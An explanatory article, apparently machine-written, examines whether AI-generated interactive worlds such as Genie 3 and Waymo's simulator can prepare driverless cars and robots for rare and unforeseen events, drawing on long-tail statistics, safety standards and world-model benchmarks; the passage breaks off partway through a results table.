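# Can generated worlds prepare robots and driverless cars for events they have never met?

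## The idea of practising rare events in generated worlds

Robots and driverless cars learn much of what they do from examples, but these almost never include some of the events that matter most for safety. Developers can stage or simulate such events. A recent kind of simulator is an AI system that generates an interactive world, often from a written description, that responds to the machine's actions. Developers hope that practising in these worlds will prepare machines for events they have never met on a road or in a building.

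An early case of staging dates from October 2015, when Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, asked children visiting Google with their families in Halloween costumes to hang around its parked cars. This gave the sensors and software extra practice at recognising children of every shape and size, even in odd costumes, according to Waymo's *Making sure our software won't get spooked by vampires* (2015). The project taught its cars to drive more cautiously near children, who may dart across the road or disappear behind a parked car, but the cars could do this only once the software had detected a child. Korosec (2015), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, reported that Google then had 48 self-driving vehicles on public streets and that they had covered nearly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

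In February 2026 Waymo showed a simulated drive past a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Waymo (2026) generated the scene, like others with an elephant and a tornado, using its Waymo World Model, which it adapted from a more general system called Genie 3. The aim resembles that of Google's Halloween exercise in 2015. The children in that exercise were real, so the sensor recordings were true to life, but the software could learn only from the costumes that turned up that week, and the cars stood still. Engineers can give a generated pedestrian any costume they can describe and have it step in front of a moving car without endangering anyone. However, it may not look or move as a real pedestrian would.

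### Agents, policies and the long tail

Driverless cars and warehouse robots are embodied agents, AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into actions. A car's policy takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs steering, acceleration and braking. Programmers train a policy by adjusting the numerical settings of a neural network until it performs well on the training data, which may be recordings of human driving or practice runs scored by a computer. A policy tends to be most reliable in situations that resemble its training data. In a situation unlike that data, called "out of distribution", the policy will still produce an action, but training has not tested whether that action is good.

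Unusual situations are hard to prepare for because of the long tail, the very many kinds of event that are each rare but together are not. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and that a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. A fleet would then meet an odd event of some kind about every 10,000 miles, roughly the distance Google's cars drove in a week in 2015. But in its first 1.3 million miles, it would have only about a 1% chance of recording any particular kind. More driving would fill only some of the gaps. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Over that distance, the imagined fleet would meet each kind twice on average, but if the events occur independently, roughly 1,350 of the 10,000 kinds would still be missing from its records.

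Some of the missing kinds of event are easy to name, such as an elephant on the road or furniture floating down a flooded street. From here on, a rare event is one that developers can name but have few or no recordings of. An unforeseen event is one of a kind they had not thought of before it happened.

### Three kinds of simulator

In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the development of Genie with Shlomi Fruchter, says one use of a simulated world is to train AI agents, because training them in the real world would be dangerous and costly. But developers had simulators long before Genie, and the older kinds handle rare events in different ways.

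In a hand-built simulator, programmers write the rules. A physics engine, also used in video games, computes from equations how bodies fall, slide and collide, and designers supply the streets, vehicles and people. Engineers can inspect the rules and repeat a run exactly, but the simulator contains only what people have built into it. To include a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, someone has to model the costume and how a person walks in it.

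Reconstruction methods, such as neural radiance fields (NeRFs) and Gaussian splatting, start from recordings instead. They turn camera images of a real place into an explicit three-dimensional representation, which a computer can use to draw the place from new viewpoints. The result can be very faithful near the camera's original path. It degrades further away because the recordings do not cover what the agent would see there. Waymo reports visual breakdowns when a simulated route strays too far from the original drive. These methods also have no images from which to reconstruct an event that nobody recorded.

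Developers train a learned world model, mostly on video, to predict what an agent will observe next from what it has observed and what it does. The model contains no hand-written physics or stored copy of a place. Fruchter compares this training with that of a language model, which forms a representation of language by learning to predict the next word. He says that if water spills or rain falls in one of Genie's worlds, the model produces the effect itself, without a game engine. The idea is older than the current systems, and Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term "world model".

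A learned world model can generate a wider range of situations, but it offers fewer guarantees. Its code contains no rule against a car passing through a wall, so if a generated car stops at the wall, it does so because training made that the likely continuation. Developers also mix the methods. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reported that, at Google's 2026 developer conference, the Genie team added real locations from Street View as starting points from which the model generates its own world.

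### One step of the loop

For example, a driving agent's policy receives the current frame of a generated street, in which a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and returns an action, such as light braking. The world model uses that action and the frames so far to compute the next frame, in which the pedestrian is slightly closer, but not as close as if the car had kept its speed. This new frame joins the history and goes to the policy, which returns the agent's next action.

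In symbols, let *o*ₜ be the observation at step *t* and *a*ₜ the action. The policy chooses *a*ₜ on the basis of *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ. The world model then draws the next observation from a learned probability distribution,

*p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ).

The agent experiences the generated street only through repeated draws of this kind. A recorded video, by contrast, carries on as before if the agent brakes. But each frame the model generates depends on its own earlier frames, so a small error can affect everything that follows.

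*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier version of Google DeepMind's system generates each step. An encoder compresses each frame into a grid of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, predicts the next grid from the past grids and the latest keyboard action, and a decoder turns that grid into a picture. Different actions from the same starting frame produce different continuations, so an agent can try both braking and swerving in the same situation. Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

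Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and ran in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report a speed of 24 frames per second and a visual memory of up to a minute. If an agent turns away from a building and comes back within that time, the building should still be there, with the same trees beside it.

The feature most relevant to rare events is what DeepMind calls "promptable world events". While a world is running, a user can type an instruction that changes the weather or adds an object or character. The text becomes another input to the loop, alongside the past frames and the agent's action. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* described a demonstration in which a text prompt made a herd of deer appear on a ski slope while a skier was on the way down. The animals' movements were not very realistic. Still, a developer with this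 tool can begin with an ordinary drive and introduce the event halfway through, which is closer to how such events happen in life than a scene that opens with the event already in view.

DeepMind also placed SIMA, its agent for virtual 3D settings, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals to pursue. Genie 3 received only SIMA's navigation actions and no information about the goals, so an agent learning from this kind of practice would need a separate system to score its actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter present the exercise as a check that such worlds are compatible with future agent training. They do not report that SIMA improved, and it had no physical body to test afterwards. They also list limits that matter for traffic in particular, including the narrow range of actions an agent can take and the difficulty of modelling several independent agents in one scene.

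Genie 3 opened to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Its successor, Genie 4, was announced on 27 October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*) and opened to eligible subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie 4 adds sound, more natural human movement and free-form text edits during a run. It holds a scene together for up to two minutes, which The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans, physics, and sound?* calls double the limit of Genie 3. The doubling probably refers to Genie 3's one-minute memory, since DeepMind had earlier claimed "several minutes" of broad consistency for that model. DeepMind says details and objects can still drift in Genie 4, especially in long runs or after several complex edits. Genie 3 remains the more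 useful example here because Waymo built its driving simulator on it.

### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind practice in generated worlds is rarely set out in full. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. Some events that matter are too rare for developers to collect.
2. A generator can produce these events without recordings of them.
3. What the generator produces is accurate enough to teach the right response.
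4. Practice on a generated event improves the agent's behaviour in the real version of that event.
5. Practice on many generated events improves the agent's behaviour in events that nobody generated.

Premises 1 to 4 together imply the modest claim that practice helps with rare events that someone thought to generate. The strong claim, that practice helps with unforeseen events too, also requires premise 5.

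Premise 2 is easy to overrate, because "without recordings" can only mean without recordings from the developer's own machines. Waymo attributes the range of its simulator to the very large and diverse set of videos on which DeepMind trained Genie 3. That set may well include elephants, floods and people in dinosaur costumes, even if Waymo's cars have never recorded them. The premise is much less secure for events that nobody has filmed.

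The accuracy premise 3 requires depends on the response being taught. Generated deer that move stiffly may be good enough to teach a car to brake for large animals, but they would be a poor guide to which way a frightened deer will jump. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that an agent that learns from faulty physics may become "very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation". Checking that the images look right to people is a weak safeguard against this, because a policy can learn to rely on a pattern that viewers miss and that real streets don't contain, such as a faint shimmer around inserted objects.

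Premise 4 is a claim about transfer, which is improvement in real situations that comes from practice in simulated ones. Developers can test it directly by training two copies of a policy, only one of them with the generated event, and comparing how the two behave in the real event.

Unlike the other premises, premise 5 concerns events that are on nobody's list. It may be true, because an agent that has practised with thousands of strange obstacles might learn something general, such as slowing down for any large thing in its path even if it cannot tell what the thing is. However, every generated event begins with a prompt from a person or a program, and the events they come up with may share features that an unforeseen event lacks. Practice with a generated lion would plausibly help a car respond to an escaped tiger, but it is harder to see how it would help when the road has just collapsed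 into a sinkhole. Premise 5 could therefore be true of events similar to the practised ones and false of the rest, and premises 1 to 4 do not settle how widely it holds.

### Who makes which claim

Waymo's statements mostly fit the modest claim. The company describes events such as the tornado as "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", which is premise 1, and says that Genie 3 lets it explore situations its fleet never directly observed, which is premise 2. By simulating them, it writes, "we proactively prepare the Waymo Driver for some of the most rare" scenarios, which stops short of claiming to cover them all. But Waymo also speaks of "ensuring" that its cars can handle long-tail challenges before they meet them. This goes beyond the evidence in its announcement, which doesn't compare cars that had this practice with cars that had not.

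DeepMind's language is more ambitious and harder to interpret. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that prompted events widen the range of scenarios available to agents "learning from experience to handle unexpected situations". If "unexpected" means unexpected by the agent, this fits the modest claim, since the deer on the ski slope would surprise the agent but not the engineer who typed the prompt. The example that Fruchter gave to journalists, a self-driving car that learns to avoid a pedestrian who walks in front of it, fits too. Other phrases suggest a stronger claim. The Genie 2 announcement offers the prospect of a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds", and DeepMind speaks of "infinitely variable simulations" for Genie 4. Part of that variety could be many versions of the same flood, which would still fit the modest claim. But a developer who only wanted to work through a list of known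 dangers would have little use for limitless new worlds. The phrase makes most sense if variety itself is supposed to prepare an agent for events that are not on the list.

TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) reports that Parker-Holder has also spoken of a "Move 37 moment" for embodied agents. Move 37 was a move in the board game Go, found by DeepMind's program AlphaGo, that strong human players would have been unlikely to choose. On this account, real data are too scarce to cover every scenario, and unlimited simulated worlds might let robots discover their own solutions. This hope differs from premise 5, though the two are easily confused. AlphaGo found a new move in a game whose rules never changed and which it had practised in exactly that form, whereas an unforeseen event is more like a change in the rules.

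The same researcher has made a smaller claim that may be the easiest to defend. He told journalists at the launch of Genie 3 that nobody would yet use Genie as the only training environment, but that if an agent acts unsafely in a generated setting, that is worth knowing even when the setting is imperfect. Here the generated world is a test, and the agent need not learn from it. This use requires premises 1 and 2 and a looser version of premise 3, but neither of the premises about practice.

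## Rare, unforeseen and unforeseeable events

Premise 1, that some events that matter are too rare for developers to collect, is close to certain for any single kind of event. Fatal crashes are the best-measured case. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) estimate that driverless cars as safe as human drivers would travel about 100 million miles between fatal crashes on average. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compares severe crashes to lottery wins. He points out that a study of a million Powerball tickets would probably find no grand prize, though the grand prize is arguably the most important outcome in the game.

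However, rarity explains fewer failures than one might expect. Koopman counts anything missing or under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is in life. His team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it on rain or construction zones. Recording more data in those conditions would have helped, without any generated world. But more data does not always fix the problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, which are not rare.

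### Three kinds of event

Practice in generated worlds depends on whether developers can name an event and whether a generator can produce it. "Named" events are those that developers can describe and the generator can produce, such as an elephant on the road. "Reachable" events are those that nobody has named but that the generator could still produce, for example from a prompt written by a program or after a random change to a street layout. An event is "out of reach" if the generator cannot produce it, or cannot produce the part that matters, whether or not anyone has named it.

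Practice on a named event requires only premises 1 to 4, as does practice on a reachable event that the search happens to find. For all other events, the agent must rely on premise 5 or on a fallback (a cautious action such as slowing, stopping or asking a human).

An event can also be unforeseen by one party and familiar to another. Designers may overlook something that appears in the generator's training videos and that it would produce on request. An agent may never have met a situation that its designers have discussed for years. Generators and agents do not foresee events as designers do, so for them "unforeseen" can only mean missing from what the generator can produce or from what the agent has trained on. Koopman judges novelty by the agent's training data, regardless of whether people find the situation odd. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019)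 gives the example of a light haze that makes a perception system fail, although a human test designer would see nothing remarkable in it.

Five hard cases show how these distinctions work in practice.

| Event | Can developers name it? | Can a generator produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Child in a costume | Yes, and Google staged it in 2015 | Yes, though the movements may be wrong |
| Elephant on the road | Yes | Yes, and Waymo has done so |
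| Flooded road | Yes | Its appearance, yes; the depth and force of the water are harder |
| City-wide power cut | Yes | Dark traffic lights at one junction, yes; its effect on a whole fleet, not if the model generates only one car's surroundings |
| Pedestrian trapped under the car | Yes, if they think about what can follow a collision | The collision, yes; the person may be out of sight of the cameras and lidar |

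Like the child and the elephant, the other three events are easy to name, but each has a part that a generator of ordinary street views cannot produce. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo cars, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, which describes such events as inevitable yet beyond the cars' experience. Engineers know about power cuts, but it takes more thought to foresee that many cars might need human help in the same minute. Koopman, Kane and Black had warned in 2019 that events can affect many cars at once, and gave examples including floods and Halloween costumes.

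Probably no event is unforeseeable in principle. A camera image is a finite grid of pixels with a finite number of colours, so a car could record only a finite, though enormous, number of different clips of a given length. People could usually have described an event beforehand if they can describe it afterwards, but they lack the time to search through all the possibilities. Koopman stresses that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. If a street scene can have 100 ordinary features, there are about 75 million ways to choose five of them, and small differences can change the right response. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go once the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

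Two kinds of event come closer to being unforeseeable. The first involves things that do not exist yet. When engineers built the first self-driving prototypes, for example, there were no rental scooters strewn across pavements. The second is deliberate interference by someone who knows which situations a car has practised and can create a different one to confuse it.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

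The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. For example, the perception software may run exactly as its programmers intended and still fail to recognise what is ahead. Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios into four areas, based on whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Area 3 contains the unknown hazardous scenarios.

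Developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly. For unknown scenarios, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. They must also keep monitoring the cars in operation, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the SOTIF standard lists 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for working out how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

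"Known" in this scheme means known to people in advance, so known scenarios correspond roughly to named events. Unknown scenarios include both reachable and out-of-reach events, a distinction that makes sense only once there is a generator. Random generation can help to move scenarios from unknown to known. Another standard, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), includes an annex on constrained random testing, in which a program varies scenarios at random within set limits to find critical ones that nobody had identified. These scenarios become known only when somebody looks at the results. If a policy trains overnight on a million random scenes and one of them contains a toppled crane, the policy has trained on a crane, but the safety team still does not know that cranes are a hazard.

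The areas also measure the number of scenarios, not risk. A developer could remove thousands of scenarios from area 3 without making the car noticeably safer if they rarely occur. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that industry standards emphasise specific, identified hazards and carry over assumptions from cars with a human supervisor. Koopman remarked in a 2020 essay on safety metrics that a system that corrects a human driver's mistakes is worth having even if it works only nine times out of ten. A driverless car has no human driver to take over when its system fails.

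### The curse of rarity

An agent may struggle to learn from a rare event even when its developers know all about it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical moments are so scarce, and driving involves so many variables, that ordinary data bury the little information about them. They call this the curse of rarity and derive it from the way neural networks learn. In their view, the shape of the tail of the distribution of events is not essential to the problem.

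At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes for each one the gradient, which is the direction in which the network's settings, θ, should move to raise the score on that example. It then moves θ along the average of these gradients. Suppose that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out in the long run, so that only critical examples contribute to the direction of learning. In any one batch, the ordinary gradients will not cancel exactly, and what is left over is noise. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one in which they set the ordinary gradients to zero. Both point the right way on average, but under certain assumptions

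Var(all examples) ≥ (1/ρ) × Var(critical examples only),

where ρ is the proportion of examples that are critical. If ρ is one in a million, the usual average has at least a million times the variance. Since variance falls in proportion to the size of the batch, the program would need a million times as much data to make up the difference. Success makes this worse, because a safer car has fewer close calls to learn from.

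The factor 1/ρ is based on the assumption that critical and ordinary examples have gradients of similar size. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's settings are still random. Once the network handles ordinary traffic well, ordinary examples should produce only small gradients and therefore less noise. The factor of a million therefore describes early training better than the last improvements to a car that already drives well.

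One remedy is to train mostly on critical examples. These need careful selection, since the 2022 version of the argument includes near misses as well as crashes. Liu's group has applied a similar idea to testing. The researchers surrounded a real car on a test track with virtual traffic and trained the virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations. They removed information irrelevant to safety, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre. University of Michigan (2023) reports that this can make testing thousands of times faster. Liu and Feng also suggest making agents better at generalising, since people learn to drive in under 100 hours. Another of their suggestions is to make dangerous situations less common, for instance with roadside sensors.

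This argument favours generated worlds, at least for events that a developer can name. A developer who can type "elephant" can fill a batch with elephants so that they are no longer rare in the training data, but someone has to know to include them.

### Correcting for exaggerated danger

If a third of an agent's simulated drives include an animal on the road, its crash rate in simulation will not match its crash rate on real roads. Importance sampling is the standard correction. The tester simulates rare events more often than they occur and then weights each run to undo the exaggeration. Let *p*(*x*) be the real probability of scenario *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. After *n* runs, the estimated crash rate is

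(1/*n*) Σ *c*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *c* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car in one encounter in a million, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Each of those runs then has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 1/100,000. If the car hits the pedestrian in 50 of 10,000 runs, the estimate is one collision in 20 million encounters. Without importance sampling, the tester would need 20 million runs on average to see one collision.

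The saving depends on knowing *p*, which usually comes from a base model of how road users behave. Researchers fit such models mainly to records of ordinary traffic, so the models have the least data on rare behaviour. If pedestrians step out once in 100,000 encounters, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that models fitted to everyday driving reproduce common traffic well but greatly underestimate the probability of dangerous situations, and that simulators using them often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates.

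An event with zero probability in the base model is a bigger problem, because its weight is zero however often the tester simulates it. In his 2020 essay, Koopman describes a self-driving test car that encountered kangaroos in Australia. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground. That assumption fails when a kangaroo jumps, and a billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have revealed the fault.

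Importance sampling also becomes erratic in complicated scenes, because the weights are multiplied together. If each of 20 road users contributes a factor of either one half or two, the weight of the whole scene can range from about a millionth to about a million, and a few runs may determine the result. Liu and Feng say this has confined many existing methods to short scenes with few moving objects.

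A prompted world model does not supply the missing probabilities. When an engineer types "elephant", the model generates what might happen if an elephant is there, so its output doesn't show how likely that is. The number of elephants in the model's training videos doesn't show this either, since it reflects what people like to film. Engineers still have to get frequencies from observations of real roads. These frequencies matter for training as well as testing, because an agent that learns to expect danger far too often may brake for no reason, which can cause collisions.

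### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman's main objection concerns events that nobody puts into the simulator. Developers often improve a car by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that this cycle might never make a car acceptably safe if the world contains enough different surprises. Simulation has the same problem, according to his slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), because it "only tests things you have thought of".

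A calculation in the slides compares two imaginary worlds, and it can be redone for the 200 million miles that Waymo has driven. Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise every 50,000 miles. In world A, these surprises come from 200 types of event, each of which occurs once per 10 million miles. In world B, they come from 200,000 types, each of which occurs once per 10 billion miles. The figures are invented, though one event per 50,000 miles happens to match the rate at which self-driving systems in California disengaged in 2021, according to Liu and Feng (2022).

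| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in 200 million miles | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Average sightings of each type | 20 | 0.02 |
| Types seen at least once | Practically all 200 | About 3,960 of 200,000 (2%) |
| Miles between events once developers have fixed every type seen | Practically no events left | About 51,000 |
| Share of events covered by simulating 1,000 named types | Up to 100% | 0.5% |

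Until the fixes begin, the two fleets have the same safety record. In world A, the developers could finish the repairs without a generator. In world B, four thousand repairs barely change the rate of surprises, and even perfect practice on 1,000 named types removes only one event in 200. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, concludes that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails. That is true of world B as described but not of world A. Which world real roads resemble is an open question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

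A developer in world B could generate prompts in large numbers. If a program drew them evenly from the 200,000 types, 100,000 prompts would cover about 39% of the types and a million would cover more than 99%. "Things you have thought of" is therefore a weaker limit than it was in 2018, since a program can now produce scenes that no engineer has imagined. But no program has the list of types to draw from. A program whose prompts are based on what people have written or filmed will produce the elephant many times before it produces a dog straining on a cable leash too thin to see, which Koopman once met on the road. He expects generative AI to help with some unusual combinations but doubts that it will be enough.

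The calculation also treats every type of event as equally harmful, though developers can choose the deadliest ones to simulate. A thousand well-chosen types might then cover far more than 0.5% of the deaths. An agent also does not have to master every surprise. Human drivers cope with things they have never seen, often by slowing down until they understand the situation. Koopman regards robotaxi companies' use of remote assistants as an admission that training will not cover everything. The assistants can help only if the car detects that it is in trouble, a problem he considers far from solved.

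The most important reply is that the calculation assumes each repair fixes one type and leaves all the others as they were. If an agent that has practised with elephants also brakes for lions and Texas longhorns, these three should count as one type, and a world with 200,000 kinds of object might contain only a few hundred kinds of problem. Under premise 5, world B could therefore be close to world A. In the stop-sign example, however, nearly identical scenes call for different actions, so they would count as separate types.

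### Estimating what is still missing

A fleet's own records can help to show which world it is in. The method goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1940s, which Good published in 1953, according to *Bayesian nonparametric estimation of coverage probabilities and distinct counts from sketched data* (2022). A simple tally of past events shares out all the probability among the types already seen and leaves none for new ones, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. The Good-Turing estimate corrects this. The probability that the next event will be of a new type is roughly

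(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events seen).

This works because the next event on the road is in nearly the same position as an event removed at random from the log of 4,000. The chance that the removed event's type appears nowhere else in the log is the share of events whose type occurs only once. The chance that the next event is of a new type should be about the same.

In world A, practically no type would appear only once in the log, so the estimate would be about zero. In world B, about 3,920 types would appear only once, for an estimate of 98%. A real log would probably fall between the two. With 600 types seen once, the estimate would be 15%, or one new type about every 333,000 miles. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives an upper bound of 0.618/*n* for the method's worst-case mean squared error. For 4,000 events, that means a typical error of at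 most about 1.2 percentage points.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this reasoning to the deployment of machine-learning systems. Its measure also includes situations that appear too rarely in the data to support reliable behaviour, since a single example is seldom enough to learn from. The paper connects the problem to how ecologists estimate the number of species a survey has missed. One of their formulas, Chao's lower bound, squares the number of types seen once and divides the result by double the number seen twice. In world B, where about 39 types would turn up twice, the formula gives roughly 196,000 missing types, which is almost exactly right.

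In a 2020 essay, Koopman recommends a less formal version of the same check, tracking how often new edge cases turn up. He warns that a long stretch without new ones does not prove that none are left. If a new type turned up every 333,000 miles on average, a fleet would still have a 5% chance of finding none in a million miles.

All these estimates assume that events occur independently and that the world stays the same. A power cut that stalls hundreds of cars could be logged as hundreds of sightings of one type, which would make the estimate too low unless someone counted it as a single event. Koopman (2025) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety mailing list, that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. The estimate also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death.

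The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts the events. A log that separates brown cows from black ones will contain many more types seen only once than a log that records both as "animal on the road". It would make most sense to group two events only if tests show that practice on one improves the agent's response to the other. If events are grouped by description alone, the estimate of how much is missing could be low simply because the headings are broad.

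## What a generated world can show, and how accurately

Once developers know which events are missing from their records, they still have to generate those events (premise 2) and make them accurate enough to teach the right response (premise 3). The best-known examples for premise 2 come from Waymo's driving simulator. Most of the measurements for premise 3 come from robot arms, because a laboratory can have a robot perform a real movement and compare the result with a world model's prediction.

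### From ordinary video to a car's sensors

Waymo's cars use cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Ordinary videos show what an elephant looks like but contain no lidar readings, so Waymo trained its version of Genie 3 further to produce lidar output in the form its own sensors would give. In a generated encounter with an elephant, the policy can receive both pictures of the animal and a matching 3D point cloud.

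Engineers control these scenes in three ways. They can change the driving actions, for example to replay a real encounter in which the car gave way and see what might have happened if it had kept going. They can change the scene layout by adding other road users and deciding how they behave, switching traffic lights or redrawing the road. They can also type instructions to change the weather or the time of day, or to request an entirely invented scene. The less an engineer specifies, the more the model fills in. If an engineer types "a truck blocks the road" instead of placing a broken-down truck in the layout, the model determines where it stands.

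The published clips include a drive out of a raging fire, a tropical street covered in snow, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a vehicle with furniture balanced precariously on top. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from on-road data their developers collect, so they would have few examples of such events to learn from. The clips are good evidence that the model can produce pictures of these events on request. But they are a selection, and the announcement contains no accuracy figures, benchmark results or outside evaluation, so readers can't tell from it how often the model gets a scene wrong.

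The lidar output is probably harder to get right than the pictures. Elephants appear in many videos but probably in very few lidar recordings, so the model presumably has to infer their lidar points from how lidar responds to trucks and pedestrians. That may be accurate enough for a large solid animal. It is more doubtful for floodwater and smoke, because water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor and smoke can scatter it.

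### New combinations and new extremes

A generator can put snow on a tropical street that nobody has filmed in snow, because it has learned about snow and palm trees from separate videos. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using videos simple enough to measure. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets, and they reserved ten of them for testing.

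The researchers judged 67% of a generator's videos of unseen sets to be physically implausible when it had trained on only six sets, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Still, it supports the idea that a generator with enough varied training can combine familiar things in new ways.

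The same generators failed outside the range of their training data. In one test, a ball rolled across the screen at constant speed. For sizes and speeds within the training range, the average error in the ball's velocity was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring method. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and neither more data nor larger networks reliably reduced it. Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators were imitating the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. For example, a generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball turn round in the middle of the screen.

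How strange a rare event looks is a poor guide to how well a generator will handle it. An elephant on a suburban road is bizarre, but a generator may handle it well because the scene combines familiar things. A car hitting deep water at motorway speed looks more ordinary, but the impact may be faster than any in the training videos. An engineer cannot tell from a convincing picture whether the generator is combining familiar things or going beyond its training videos.

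The largest network in these experiments had 456 million adjustable settings and learned only from simple animations, while current generators learn from huge collections of real video. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent generators as much better than those first tested on Physics-IQ, a set of real filmed events that test physical understanding. But later tests still show large gaps.

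Even a generator that could combine everything it had learned would rarely produce an elephant without being prompted to. It is trained to predict likely continuations, and an ordinary suburban street usually continues as more ordinary street. If its predictions matched real frequencies exactly, elephants would appear in unprompted simulations as rarely as they do on real roads.

### Looking right and being right

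A generated scene can be accurate in at least three ways: in how things look, what physically happens, and how people and animals behave. On a flooded street, the water should look like water, the car should lose its grip at the right depth, and pedestrians should wade where real ones would. A driving policy that only has to stop at the flood mainly needs the scene to look right, but one that has to drive past people wading in it also needs accurate physics and behaviour.

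Video generators are much better at making scenes look convincing than at making them obey physics. *Principia* (2026) tested whether six leading video generators preserve the relationships that physical laws require. None scored above 0.45 on its physics measure, though all scored around 0.8 for visual quality. Larger models did not always do better, and in two families of generator they did worse than smaller ones on at least one phenomenon.

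The results also vary widely between systems. In *MMGR* (2025), OpenAI's Sora 2 succeeded in 76% of tests of physical concepts and Google's Veo 3 in about 42%. When solid objects collided, Sora 2 succeeded every time and Veo 3 never did. A developer therefore cannot assume that one generator handles collisions just because another does. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that current generators do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

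### Predictions compared with real robots

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured physical consequences directly. The researchers recorded human hands and two types of robot picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The test set has 335 recordings, each with several attempts, and about 40% of the attempts in the human-controlled recordings fail. The researchers gave world models the opening picture and the exact sequence of movements, then compared each predicted video with what actually happened.

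In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit but the world model shows a successful grasp. Duan and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as a measure of how often such errors occur. In an example of the opposite error, the robot closes all the drawers but the predicted video leaves one open, even though the arm moves almost correctly.

All seven models tested were better at predicting the position of the arm or hand than that of the object it handled. Cosmos 3, a model from Nvidia, scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of a robot arm but 45.4 for the position of the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The difference makes sense because the model receives the arm's movements as an input but must predict what the object will do when the arm touches it. An engineer who checks only that a simulated robot obeys its commands will therefore miss the larger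 errors, which are in predicting the object.

The table gives scores for five models on AgiBot's G2 robot, over the first 30 seconds and over the whole recording of about two minutes. "Outcome" measures how well the predicted result matches statements about the real one, such as that the gripper is holding the green cup. "Position" measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real paths.

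| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
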